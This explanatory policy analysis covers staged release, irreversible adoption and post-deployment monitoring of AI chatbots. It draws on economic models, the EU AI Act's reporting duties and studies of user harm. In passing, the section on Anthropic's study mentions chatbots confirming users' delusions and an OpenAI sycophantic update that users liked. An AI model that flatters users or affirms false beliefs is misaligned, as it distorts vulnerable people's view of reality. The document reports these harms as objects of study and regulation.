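Staged rollouts and sandboxes both end in a decision to expand or withdraw a system, which protects people only if withdrawal works. If the harm lasts, or if society can no longer do without the system, a regulator who discovers the problem may be unable to correct it. This is a strong argument against releasing a risky system to everyone at once, but a weaker one against starting small and expanding as evidence arrives. Several economists have worked out when the slower release is better.

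### Lasting harm, lasting adoption and published models

Withdrawing a chatbot prevents new cases of harm but cannot repair some of the harm already done, such as an adolescent's lost years. The lasting damage therefore depends on how many people used the system before it was withdrawn. For such harm, the regulator's most useful control is a limit on the number of users while evidence is scarce.

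Adoption can be hard to reverse even when the harm is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. By then schools may have changed their exams, and many teachers may never have taught without a chatbot. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, add that networks and behavioural biases can lock a technology in. For example, people may stay with a product because everyone they know uses it. A government can make reversal easier by preserving alternatives, such as schools that continue to teach without chatbots.

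A developer cannot recall a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after publishing them. The developer also cannot publish them to only 1% of users, since any of them could pass the file on. A staged test therefore has to come before publication, while the model runs only on the developer's own servers.

Under OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion, a harm is either permanent or not, but a regulator deciding how fast to allow a release needs to know how much of the harm would remain after the release was withdrawn, and for how many people.

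### A two-period example

Suppose full use of a system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, in which case full use also causes harm of 40 a period. On average, full use is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 a period. If only a tenth of people use the system, the benefit and the harm are both a tenth as large.

If withdrawal is possible, immediate full release is the best choice. Its expected value is 2 in the first period, by the end of which everyone knows whether the system is harmful. In the second period, there is an 80% chance that the system is harmless and people keep it, for a value of 10. Otherwise they withdraw it, for a value of 0. The total expected value is 2 + 8 = 10. If the regulator first allows release to only 10% of people, and this is enough to show whether the system is harmful, the total is 0.2 + 8 = 8.2. This is 1.8 lower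 because most people go without the system in the first period.

If withdrawal is impossible, full release is worth only 2 + 2 = 4. The value of starting with 10% now depends on *d*, the chance that the stage detects the harm if there is any. The second period can go in three ways:

- The system is harmless and everyone gets it, which contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- The system is harmful and the stage detects this. The first 10% of users are stuck with a net loss of 3, which contributes −0.2*d* × 3 = −0.6*d*.
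- The system is harmful and the stage misses it. Everyone gets the system and the net loss is 30, which contributes −0.2(1 − *d*) × 30 = −6(1 − *d*).

Adding the 0.2 from the first period gives 2.2 + 5.4*d*, so staging is better than full release only if *d* exceeds one third. A stage is worth 7.6 if it always detects the harm and 2.2 if it never does, because in that case the benefits are delayed and the regulator learns nothing.

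False alarms slightly raise the value *d* must exceed for staging to be the better choice. If the stage wrongly flags a harmless system 2.5% of the time, that value is about 37%. A longer second period lowers it by much more. If the second period lasts ten times as long as the first, *d* only has to exceed about 3.3% (ignoring false alarms), because a mistake would affect everyone for so long.

If the stage always detects the harm, it is better than full release whenever the chance that withdrawal would fail is above one third, so the regulator does not have to be sure that it would fail. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first run the model on its own servers for 10% of people, and publish the weights only if no harm appears. This is worth 2.2 + 6*d*, which is better than immediate publication if *d* exceeds 0.3. But the trial would not test what people do with the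 model once they can modify it.

### Gradual adoption when some sectors cannot switch back

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector already using it may be unable to switch back. The model assumes that people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system, so the damage grows with the technology's capability.

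Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the main numerical example, the initial chance is 20%, and a disaster, if there is to be one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still to come after *t* quiet years is then

*μ*(*t*) = 0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) / (0.8 + 0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*))

One year without a disaster lowers the chance of one from 20% to 19.2%, and 20 such years lower it only to 8.4%. Because confidence grows slowly, adoption should start late, in the sectors where damage would be smallest, and speed up once a disaster has become unlikely.

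Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it, and that a disaster would cost each sector one to five times its output. If the new technology's output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best path takes almost 60 years. By their formula, the first sectors would adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last would adopt it later. The last sectors would wait longer because the potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay gives up only a small part of the very large expected gains.

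Private firms adopt AI too early because they count only the damage they would bear. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. The government could correct this by taxing each sector differently, but it would have to know the damage in each. A single tax for all sectors cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest banning it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though it involves no supervised trial. Under such a ban, a government might allow chatbots in offices some years before allowing them in schools.

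The figures of 40 and 60 years should not guide policy on chatbots. They rest on the assumption that damage is at least as large as a sector's whole output, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are. A deeper problem is that people in the model learn about the danger at the same rate however few use the technology. The economists defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before full rollout. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, but people have to use a chatbot before anyone can find out whether it causes dependence.

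Waiting is less useful when the information comes from use. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which learning through use can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible. In the two-period example, full release is also the better choice when withdrawal is possible, with a value of 10 compared with 8.2 for the small stage.

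### Why taxes fail and a two-stage test succeeds

Economists often recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm a firm does to others. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes should release only products that are worth having. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic they are.

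Suppose that, in the two-period example, the regulator puts the chance of harm at 30% and the developer puts it at 5%. The regulator expects full use to cause a net loss of 2 per period. If the developer collects the benefit of 10 as revenue and must pay for any harm afterwards, it expects to pay 2 on average and make a profit of 8, so it releases the system. A developer that could go bankrupt before paying in full would expect to pay even less.

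The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. This can work for the final decision to release, but it does not produce a test of the right size. An optimistic developer expects the test to end in approval, so it wants to include more people than the regulator does. A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew what each developer believed, but developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate would have to be set for the average developer and would be wrong for most others.

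In Guerreiro and colleagues' solution, the regulator allows full release at once if the expected harm is small enough. Otherwise it caps the number of users during a test, then allows full release or orders withdrawal depending on the result. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and wants a test at least as large as the cap allows.

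The right size for the test depends on the ratio between the expected later gain from information and the expected loss from immediate use. In one version of the model, where a test on 1% of people has a 10% chance of being informative, the best test covers 1% of the population when the ratio is 0.2 and 9% when it is 0.6. Guerreiro and colleagues judge these outcomes by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. A regulator who is too pessimistic will set the cap too low.

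The two-stage test also works when people underestimate harm to themselves, for example when users do not expect to become dependent on a chatbot. Such users will pay more than the product is really worth to them, which gives the developer another reason to release it too widely.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that liability works badly for harms that are hard to measure or to trace to one developer. Emotional dependence is hard to measure and hard to trace. A randomised test solves part of this problem, because it can show that a chatbot increases dependence without identifying which users it harmed. But someone still has to measure dependence, or the regulator will have no result to base the second decision on.

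Their main result assumes that the regulator can reverse the first release. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which only the first decision matters, so the regulator allows a system only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. This special case describes published model weights fairly well. It understates the value of staged release for products that lock in only their own users, because limiting the first stage to 10% of people, as in the two-period example, still protects the other 90%.

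### A cap that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo, also economists at MIT, study irreversible technology directly. In their model, the level of a technology, such as its number of users, can rise but never fall. As the level rises, the firm learns more than the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks than the regulator, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how much risk it will accept, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

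That rule is an *adaptive quantity limit*. The firm may expand untaxed up to a cap, but not beyond it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own evidence. It revises the planned cap up or down as that evidence changes, but it cannot undo past expansion.

The two-period example shows why this works. Full use is worthwhile for society if the chance of harm is below 25%, since 0.25 × 40 = 10. A firm that collects the whole benefit but bears only half the harm will continue until the chance reaches 50%. If the firm stops below the cap, it must think the chance of harm is at least 50%, and a regulator with the same information would also have stopped. If the firm privately puts the chance at 35%, it will want to continue even though society would lose, and only the cap will stop it. The result is therefore never worse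 on average than if the regulator had made every decision itself.

A firm in the second position has what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Each expansion without bad news makes it just confident enough to justify the next one to itself, but not to society. If harm grows faster than benefit as the technology expands, the losses can be arbitrarily large without a hard cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo dispute AI companies' frequent argument that gradual release is safe because the companies learn from it. They argue that a little learning can be worse than none, because it can encourage a firm to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

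They also find that a regulator should not reward expansion below the cap, because a subsidised firm will be slower to stop when it gets bad news. This supports Allen's complaint about regulators who become sponsors of the firms in their sandboxes.

A drawback of a hard cap is that it also holds back a firm with strong private evidence that its product is safe, because the regulator cannot tell this firm from one that is merely hopeful. In practice, though, the firm can share its evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo point to drug trials, where a company may test a medicine on more people after each successful phase, and to British financial sandboxes, where a firm can apply to have its restrictions lifted. A chatbot developer could likewise give outside researchers the data from its first stage and ask for a higher cap.

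### A limit on speed

Capping the number of users does not by itself ensure enough time to see slow effects. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from expanding a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. The two can depend on each other. A side effect may appear only after enough time, and new evidence may change how an earlier result is interpreted.

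Their *adaptive speed limit* caps how much a technology can grow in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. As before, the technology can never shrink, and the regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how much risk it will accept. The speed limit gives the best guaranteed result under these conditions. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

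A firm that expands more slowly than the limit allows gives up some benefit now for the chance to stop later if it gets bad news. Since the firm is more willing than the regulator to take risks, the regulator would also want to slow down if it had the same information. The regulator can therefore leave a cautious firm alone and act only against one that wants to expand faster than the limit allows.

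For the invented chatbot, a speed limit might allow 100,000 users of the new version in the first year, 1 million in the second and all 10 million after that. If the new version is harmful, it causes 1,100 extra cases over the first two years, compared with 20,000 under immediate release. If it is harmless, 9.9 million people wait at least a year for an improvement, and 9 million of them wait two.

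Exposing early users is worthwhile only if their experience improves the chance of detecting the harm by enough to justify the exposure. In the two-period example with no withdrawal, suppose the regulator releases nothing in the first period but still has a chance *d* of detecting the harm, perhaps from studies of similar products. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6*d*, or 6.8 if *d* = 0.8. A 10% stage with the same chance of detection is worth about 6.5. For a new kind of companion chatbot, early users' experience probably would improve the chance by enough, because the regulator may learn little about the chatbot from studies of other products.

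Slow growth also gives people time to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a harmful technology can become safe as people develop remedies, which is harder to do once the technology is widespread. A school system, for example, could work out how to teach writing alongside chatbots before every pupil has one. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them, and they add that it may still be too early for any policy action.

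### Whether the models fit diffuse harms

The table compares the four models. The last column gives the main difficulty in applying each one to emotional dependence or loss of skills.

| Model | What cannot be undone | Recommended control | Difficulty with diffuse harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Use in some sectors after a disaster | Slow adoption, with the most dangerous sectors last | People learn at the same rate however few use the technology |
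| Guerreiro and colleagues | Nothing, in the main model | A capped test, then approval or withdrawal | Harm can remain after withdrawal |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, quantity limit | Any expansion | A cap that moves with the regulator's evidence | The regulator may have almost no evidence |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, speed limit | Any expansion | A changing cap on growth in each period | Nobody has worked out how to set or enforce the limit |

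All four depend on somebody noticing the harm, and the chance of that depends heavily on the size and length of a stage. If the developer of the invented chatbot compares 100,000 users in a stage with everyone else, the chance of detecting the extra harm is 87% over a year but only about 16% over a month. By the standard of the two-period example, only the year-long stage would be worth having. Being able to reverse a release has no benefit if the regulator never notices the harm, and less benefit if the regulator notices it late.

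The absence of reported harm is also much weaker evidence of safety than Acemoglu and Lensman assume, because a rise in dependence is far less obvious than a disaster. If the limit on the pace of release rose automatically after each year without bad news, a developer would do best by not looking for harm. Each increase in the limit should therefore require the same kind of evidence as the next stage of a rollout.

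Enforcing a cap is fairly simple while a model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can count accounts and refuse new ones. But a cap on users does not limit hours of use, so a small group of adolescents could still talk to the chatbot all day. Caps on individual developers may not limit total use either. Guerreiro and colleagues model only one developer. If ten companies each released a similar companion chatbot to a different tenth of the population, they would all comply with a 10% cap but together reach everyone. The regulator would need a shared limit for that kind of product and a fair way to divide it among the companies.

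Guerreiro and colleagues also note that they analyse a single country, and that countries need to cooperate when an AI system does harm across borders. Cooperation matters less for emotional dependence than for a pathogen, because emotional dependence mostly harms the users themselves. A country that limits companion chatbots protects many of its own residents even if its neighbours do nothing. It can also learn from countries that allow faster release, if somebody there measures the effects. National limits protect less against shifts in opinion, which can spread from users abroad. They protect least when a developer publishes a model's weights, because this can make the model available in every other country.

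## Collecting evidence after release

A regulator who adjusts a cap as evidence arrives needs to know what is happening to people who already use the system. Nobody holds all of this information. Developers store the conversations, authorities and volunteers collect reports of injuries, statistics offices and health services count outcomes across the population, and outside researchers study whatever data users or companies will share.

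| Source | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Developers and the companies that host their models | How often a chatbot or its users behave in a given way | What happens to users after they stop typing |
| Incident reports | Authorities and public databases | New or severe injuries | How common an injury is, and any harm that nobody recognises |
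| Surveys and health statistics | Statistics offices and health services | Outcomes among users and non-users | Small changes, and what the chatbot said |
| Outside researchers' data | Universities and charities | Answers to questions that developers don't ask | People who did not agree to share their data |

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Usage data can reveal small changes quickly because there is so much of it. The developer needs about 81,000 emotional-support conversations with each version of the invented chatbot to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% in the share in which it behaves harmfully. If half the users have each version, collecting these conversations takes about three hours, whereas detecting the resulting rise in dependence takes a year.

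The three-hour figure assumes that a program can reliably recognise harmful conversations, which is difficult when they are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at 560,000 people.

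OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. Suppose that 0.05% of a chatbot's 10 million weekly users, or 5,000 people, are in crisis. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (both rates are invented) would flag 4,500 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. The developer would measure a crisis rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate.

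An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives an estimated rate of 0.05%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 0.12%, the true rate is only 0.028%, so an error of 0.02 percentage points in the false-alarm rate nearly doubles the estimate. Outsiders cannot make this correction because OpenAI did not publish error rates with its figures.

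A weekly share also gives little information about how many people are affected over a year, or for how long. If 0.15% of the invented chatbot's users show signs of attachment each week, they could be the same 15,000 people all year, which would suggest lasting dependence, or a different 15,000 each week, which would suggest brief episodes among 780,000 people in total.

The data is more useful for comparing two versions of a model, because errors that affect both equally partly cancel out. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65% in conversations about mental health and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. Even in these comparisons, the standard for a satisfactory reply is uncertain, since clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

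### Anthropic's study of users who give up their own judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team from Anthropic and two outside institutions, looked for a less obvious problem in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

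A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One example is a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Another is a user who keeps asking for messages to send to a romantic interest and appears to send them almost unchanged.

A small model first removed conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message because "it wasn't me". Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

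The researchers found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, but still above one in 10,000. The researchers also found signs that users had actually formed distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

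About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate for people who ask for personal advice.

The rates of severe cases are less certain than the sample size suggests. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every moderate conversation as severe could pass it. The first filter also excluded slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

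In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the kind of user who gives ratings may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than to others, much as users had seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic update.

For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see how a person's use changed over time. A diffuse harm would develop through such changes, for example if someone who asked for one message in March was asking for all of them by December.

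### Adverse event reporting

A developer learns nothing about an injury that the user never mentions to the chatbot. Medicine and transport deal with a similar problem through *adverse event reporting*, in which companies, professionals or members of the public report injuries and near misses to an authority. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose such a system for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*.

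Whoever designs a reporting system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may report, how quickly, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of lesser harms. A broader duty could give the authority more poor reports than it can handle or discourage people from taking part. For a chatbot, reporting might be mandatory for suicide attempts that follow a conversation about suicide, while users could choose whether to report distress.

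Such a system is cheap because the authority waits for reports instead of searching for harm itself. Cost matters, since the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) adds that a government could start small and expand the system later. It argues that policymakers were largely unaware of the harms of social media, including harms to mental health, because nobody required platforms to monitor or report them. Reports would probably have revealed some cases of self-harm sooner, but no single user could have reported a slow decline in a generation's well-being.

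### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators look for patterns in such reports with the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR. It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular injury with the same share for other products. This invented table shows how an authority might sort a year of reports about chatbots.

| | Psychiatric emergencies | All other problems | Total |
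|---|---|---|---|
| The invented chatbot | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

Psychiatric emergencies make up 30 of the 300 reports (10%) about the invented chatbot and 60 of the 2,000 (3%) about the others. The ratio of these percentages is about 3.3, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.1. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to look further when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three reports, so an investigator should read these 30 closely.

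The method is convenient because it needs no figures on how many people use each chatbot, but changes in what people report can distort its results. If 700 users complain about a price rise, the invented chatbot's total grows to 1,000 reports, the share describing emergencies falls to 3%, and the ratio drops to 1, although just as many people have had an emergency. If instead a newspaper story prompts 60 more people to report old emergencies, the ratio rises to 8.3. The ratio will also stay near 1 if all chatbots cause emergencies equally often, however many emergencies there are.

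Reports work best when each case contains evidence of its cause. If a chatbot recommends a poisonous dose of a medicine and the user takes it that evening, the transcript and a blood test connect the poisoning to the chatbot's advice. One such report may be enough to justify a correction.

Nobody can tell which cases of emotional dependence the new version caused, so people can only report dependence in general. If the new version raises the number of cases from 100,000 to 110,000 and people report 1% of them, reports will rise from 1,000 to 1,100. But greater publicity could produce the same 1,100 reports with the old version by raising the reporting rate to 1.1%. If people lost interest and reported only 0.9% of cases, reports would fall to 990 with the new version, despite the extra cases.

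### Surveys, health statistics and outside researchers

A survey can count the people who came to no harm as well as those who did. A statistics office that questions a random sample of adults can compare users with non-users on outcomes such as loneliness, which no developer can do from its own records. The main weakness is sample size. A survey of 5,000 users of the invented chatbot's new version would find about 55 cases of dependence, a rate of 1.1% with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 1.4%. That interval includes the old version's 1.0%, so the survey could not establish that dependence had risen.

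People also misremember how much they use a chatbot. If half of the variation in the hours they report is random error, the measured association between hours and loneliness will be only about half the real one. Researchers can reduce this error by asking participants for permission to check their usage records, as OpenAI and MIT did in their trial of emotional chatbot use.

Health statistics cover far more people but contain little about chatbots. Suppose one in 20 of the 10,000 extra cases leads to a clinic visit, in a country with 500,000 such visits a year. The 500 additional visits would be a rise of 0.1%, too small to notice among ordinary year-to-year changes. Doctors could ask new patients about chatbot use, but researchers would still need a comparison group to interpret the answers.

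Researchers outside the companies often have access only to public sources. Stein and colleagues mention two workarounds: estimates of website traffic, and datasets such as WildChat, which contains conversations that users agreed to share. Donated conversations let outsiders apply their own definitions of harm, but people who confide in a chatbot about loneliness have good reason not to donate those conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms.

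### Connecting data on models, applications and people

Several companies may stand between a model and the person who uses it. The language-learning app Duolingo Max, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4, while Microsoft hosts a model made by the French developer Mistral. The host can count requests by region and industry. The app's developer is more likely to know what people use it for, such as therapy or sorting job applications. Neither is likely to know what happened to those people afterwards.

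To link the data as Stein and colleagues propose, governments would ask these companies for the number of users, the volume of use in each region and industry, and the intended uses of each application. They would then compare the figures with surveys, economic statistics and incident reports.

In an invented example, the share of adults in one region who use companion chatbots rises from 2% to 12% in two years, and the share who often feel lonely rises from 20.0% to 21.5%. In a similar region, use rises only from 2% to 4%, and loneliness from 20.0% to 20.5%. Use grew by 8 percentage points more in the first region and loneliness by 1 point more, which is consistent with one extra lonely person for every eight extra users. Comparing the regions removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both, such as a national recession. It does not rule out a local cause, such as a factory closure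 in the first region, so an analyst would want to compare dozens of regions before drawing a conclusion.

Companies may not want to reveal to competitors where their products sell well, and users expect their conversations to stay private. Governments can begin with voluntary requests, but the companies that agree may differ from those that refuse. In the UK, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics oblige businesses to supply data, and Stein and colleagues suggest it as a template. Such a power wouldn't help much with models whose weights are published, because people can run them on their own computers, where no company keeps a record of their use.

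The proposal is a position paper and does not test whether connected data would have revealed any particular harm. It also recommends that governments act on the findings, noting that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective steps follow.

### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to collect some of this evidence, but only for *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas such as education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Most general chatbots do not meet this definition.

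The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, to check that it still meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider of a system that grades essays could probably comply by tracking grading errors, without finding out whether pupils were becoming worse writers.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. *How to report serious AI incidents*, by the law firm OlarteMoure, lists what the Commission's draft guidance counts as serious: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link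 with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and the authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. This is reasonable for injuries that a provider can connect to its system, but a gradual rise in dependence on AI involves no incident on a particular date that a provider could report.

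Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, have a separate duty. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty covers the models behind the largest chatbots, but it again depends on somebody identifying an incident.

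Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties the new dates to the first three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. Even if that is correct, Article 72 may have little effect for now, because it obliges providers to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

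### Monitoring and reporting in 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* examines whether reports of AI incidents contain evidence that duties like these were met. The researchers started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used a program to search the reports for words suggesting that someone had met each of nine provisions, taken from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

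In 77.1% of the incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Among the incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report. The system was withdrawn or suspended in 57.5% of cases, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the rest.

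These figures do not show that companies broke the law. Most of the incidents happened before either article could apply to anyone, and a news report may not mention monitoring that took place. The researchers also did not check the program's coding against legal experts' judgement.

In their most striking result, the researchers classify 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. This result is weaker than it looks. Their test for Article 72 treats how an incident was discovered as evidence of monitoring, so an incident that a company detected itself is likely to count as compliant by definition. The researchers also caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that many problems companies find and fix quietly never enter the database.

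The share of incidents that outsiders found is still informative about harms that become public. A regulator cannot rely on outsiders as much for diffuse harms, because a journalist without access to usage data or survey results has little to investigate.

### Failures to look for

The AI Incident Database has no *denominator*, the number of people or conversations among which the incidents occurred, so nobody can tell from it whether AI systems are becoming safer. A badly chosen denominator can also mislead. Signs of emotional attachment appear in 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users but only 0.03% of messages, and a company could quote whichever figure it preferred. If the invented chatbot has 15,000 attached users among 10 million and then gains 5 million people who use it only for spreadsheets, the rate falls from 0.15% to 0.10% even though just as many people are attached. A regulator should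 ask for the number of cases and the rate within each kind of use.

An authority can estimate under-reporting if it has a second list of the same events. Suppose hospitals identify 200 psychiatric emergencies connected with a chatbot, the reporting system contains 60, and 10 appear on both lists. Only 5% of the hospitals' cases reached the reporting system. If people report other cases at the same rate, the system's 60 reports represent about 1,200 emergencies in all. If they report hospital cases more often than other cases, the true total is higher. There is seldom a second list for emotional dependence, so the authority would have to survey people about whether they had reported their problem to anyone.

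Developers currently decide what to measure. OpenAI treats signs of emotional attachment as a safety problem in themselves. Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and dependence as conditions that may make disempowerment more likely. They count a lost skill as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Both choices are defensible, but a regulator could not use the results to compare ChatGPT with Claude or to find out whether either weakens its users' skills.

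Definitions also change, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A regulator could write the definitions itself and, whenever it changes one, have an outside body apply the old and new versions to the same sample of conversations. If 0.15% of the sample shows attachment under the old definition and 0.10% under the new one, the developer cannot present the difference as an improvement in its product.

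## Estimating how much harm occurs before it is detected and stopped

A harmful system that has been released continues to harm people while researchers collect evidence and officials decide what to do. Critics of correcting systems after release argue that most of the damage will occur before the remedy. The amount of harm before then depends on how long the delay lasts and how many people use the system in the meantime.

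### Adding up the delay

Before a harm can be stopped, it has to appear in people and then show up in the data. Analysts have to find it, officials have to accept the finding as evidence and decide on a remedy, and the developer has to carry the remedy out. The table gives hypothetical lengths for these steps. The new version of the hypothetical chatbot adds 10,000 cases a year, or about 833 a month.

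| Step | Months | Extra cases | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears in people and reaches the data | 6 | 5,000 | More frequent surveys |
| Analysts study the data | 6 | 5,000 | Writing the analysis before release |
| Officials accept the evidence and decide | 9 | 7,500 | Agreeing in advance what would justify which action |
| The developer complies | 4 | 3,300 | Keeping the previous version ready |
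| Total | 25 | 20,800 | |

The detection lag ends after 12 months, when the analysts establish that dependence has risen. More than half of the extra cases come later.

Shortening any step by a month prevents the same number of cases, so a regulator should start with the step that costs least to shorten. Surveys can be run more often, but they can't detect dependence that hasn't developed yet. Cutting a study from a year to six months would double the number of users needed in each group, from 163,000 to about 328,000.

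Deciding is probably the easiest step to shorten, because it takes preparation rather than data. Officials who agree before release which result would justify which action might need two months instead of nine, which would prevent about 5,800 cases. They would save less time if they first had to establish that a law covered the service, as with ChatGPT and the EU's Digital Services Act. Companies can also comply quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, though businesses that have built a model into their own products would need longer.

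These figures assume a constant 10 million users. If the number of users doubles every year, the extra cases over *T* years are

10,000 × (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2

Over 25 months this comes to about 46,700 cases. The last month adds about 3,400, four times as many as the first. Deciding seven months sooner would now prevent about 20,300 cases instead of 5,800, so preparation prevents the most harm when a product is growing fast.

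### Vioxx

The drug company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in May 1999. According to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), safety data on about 5,000 patients had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

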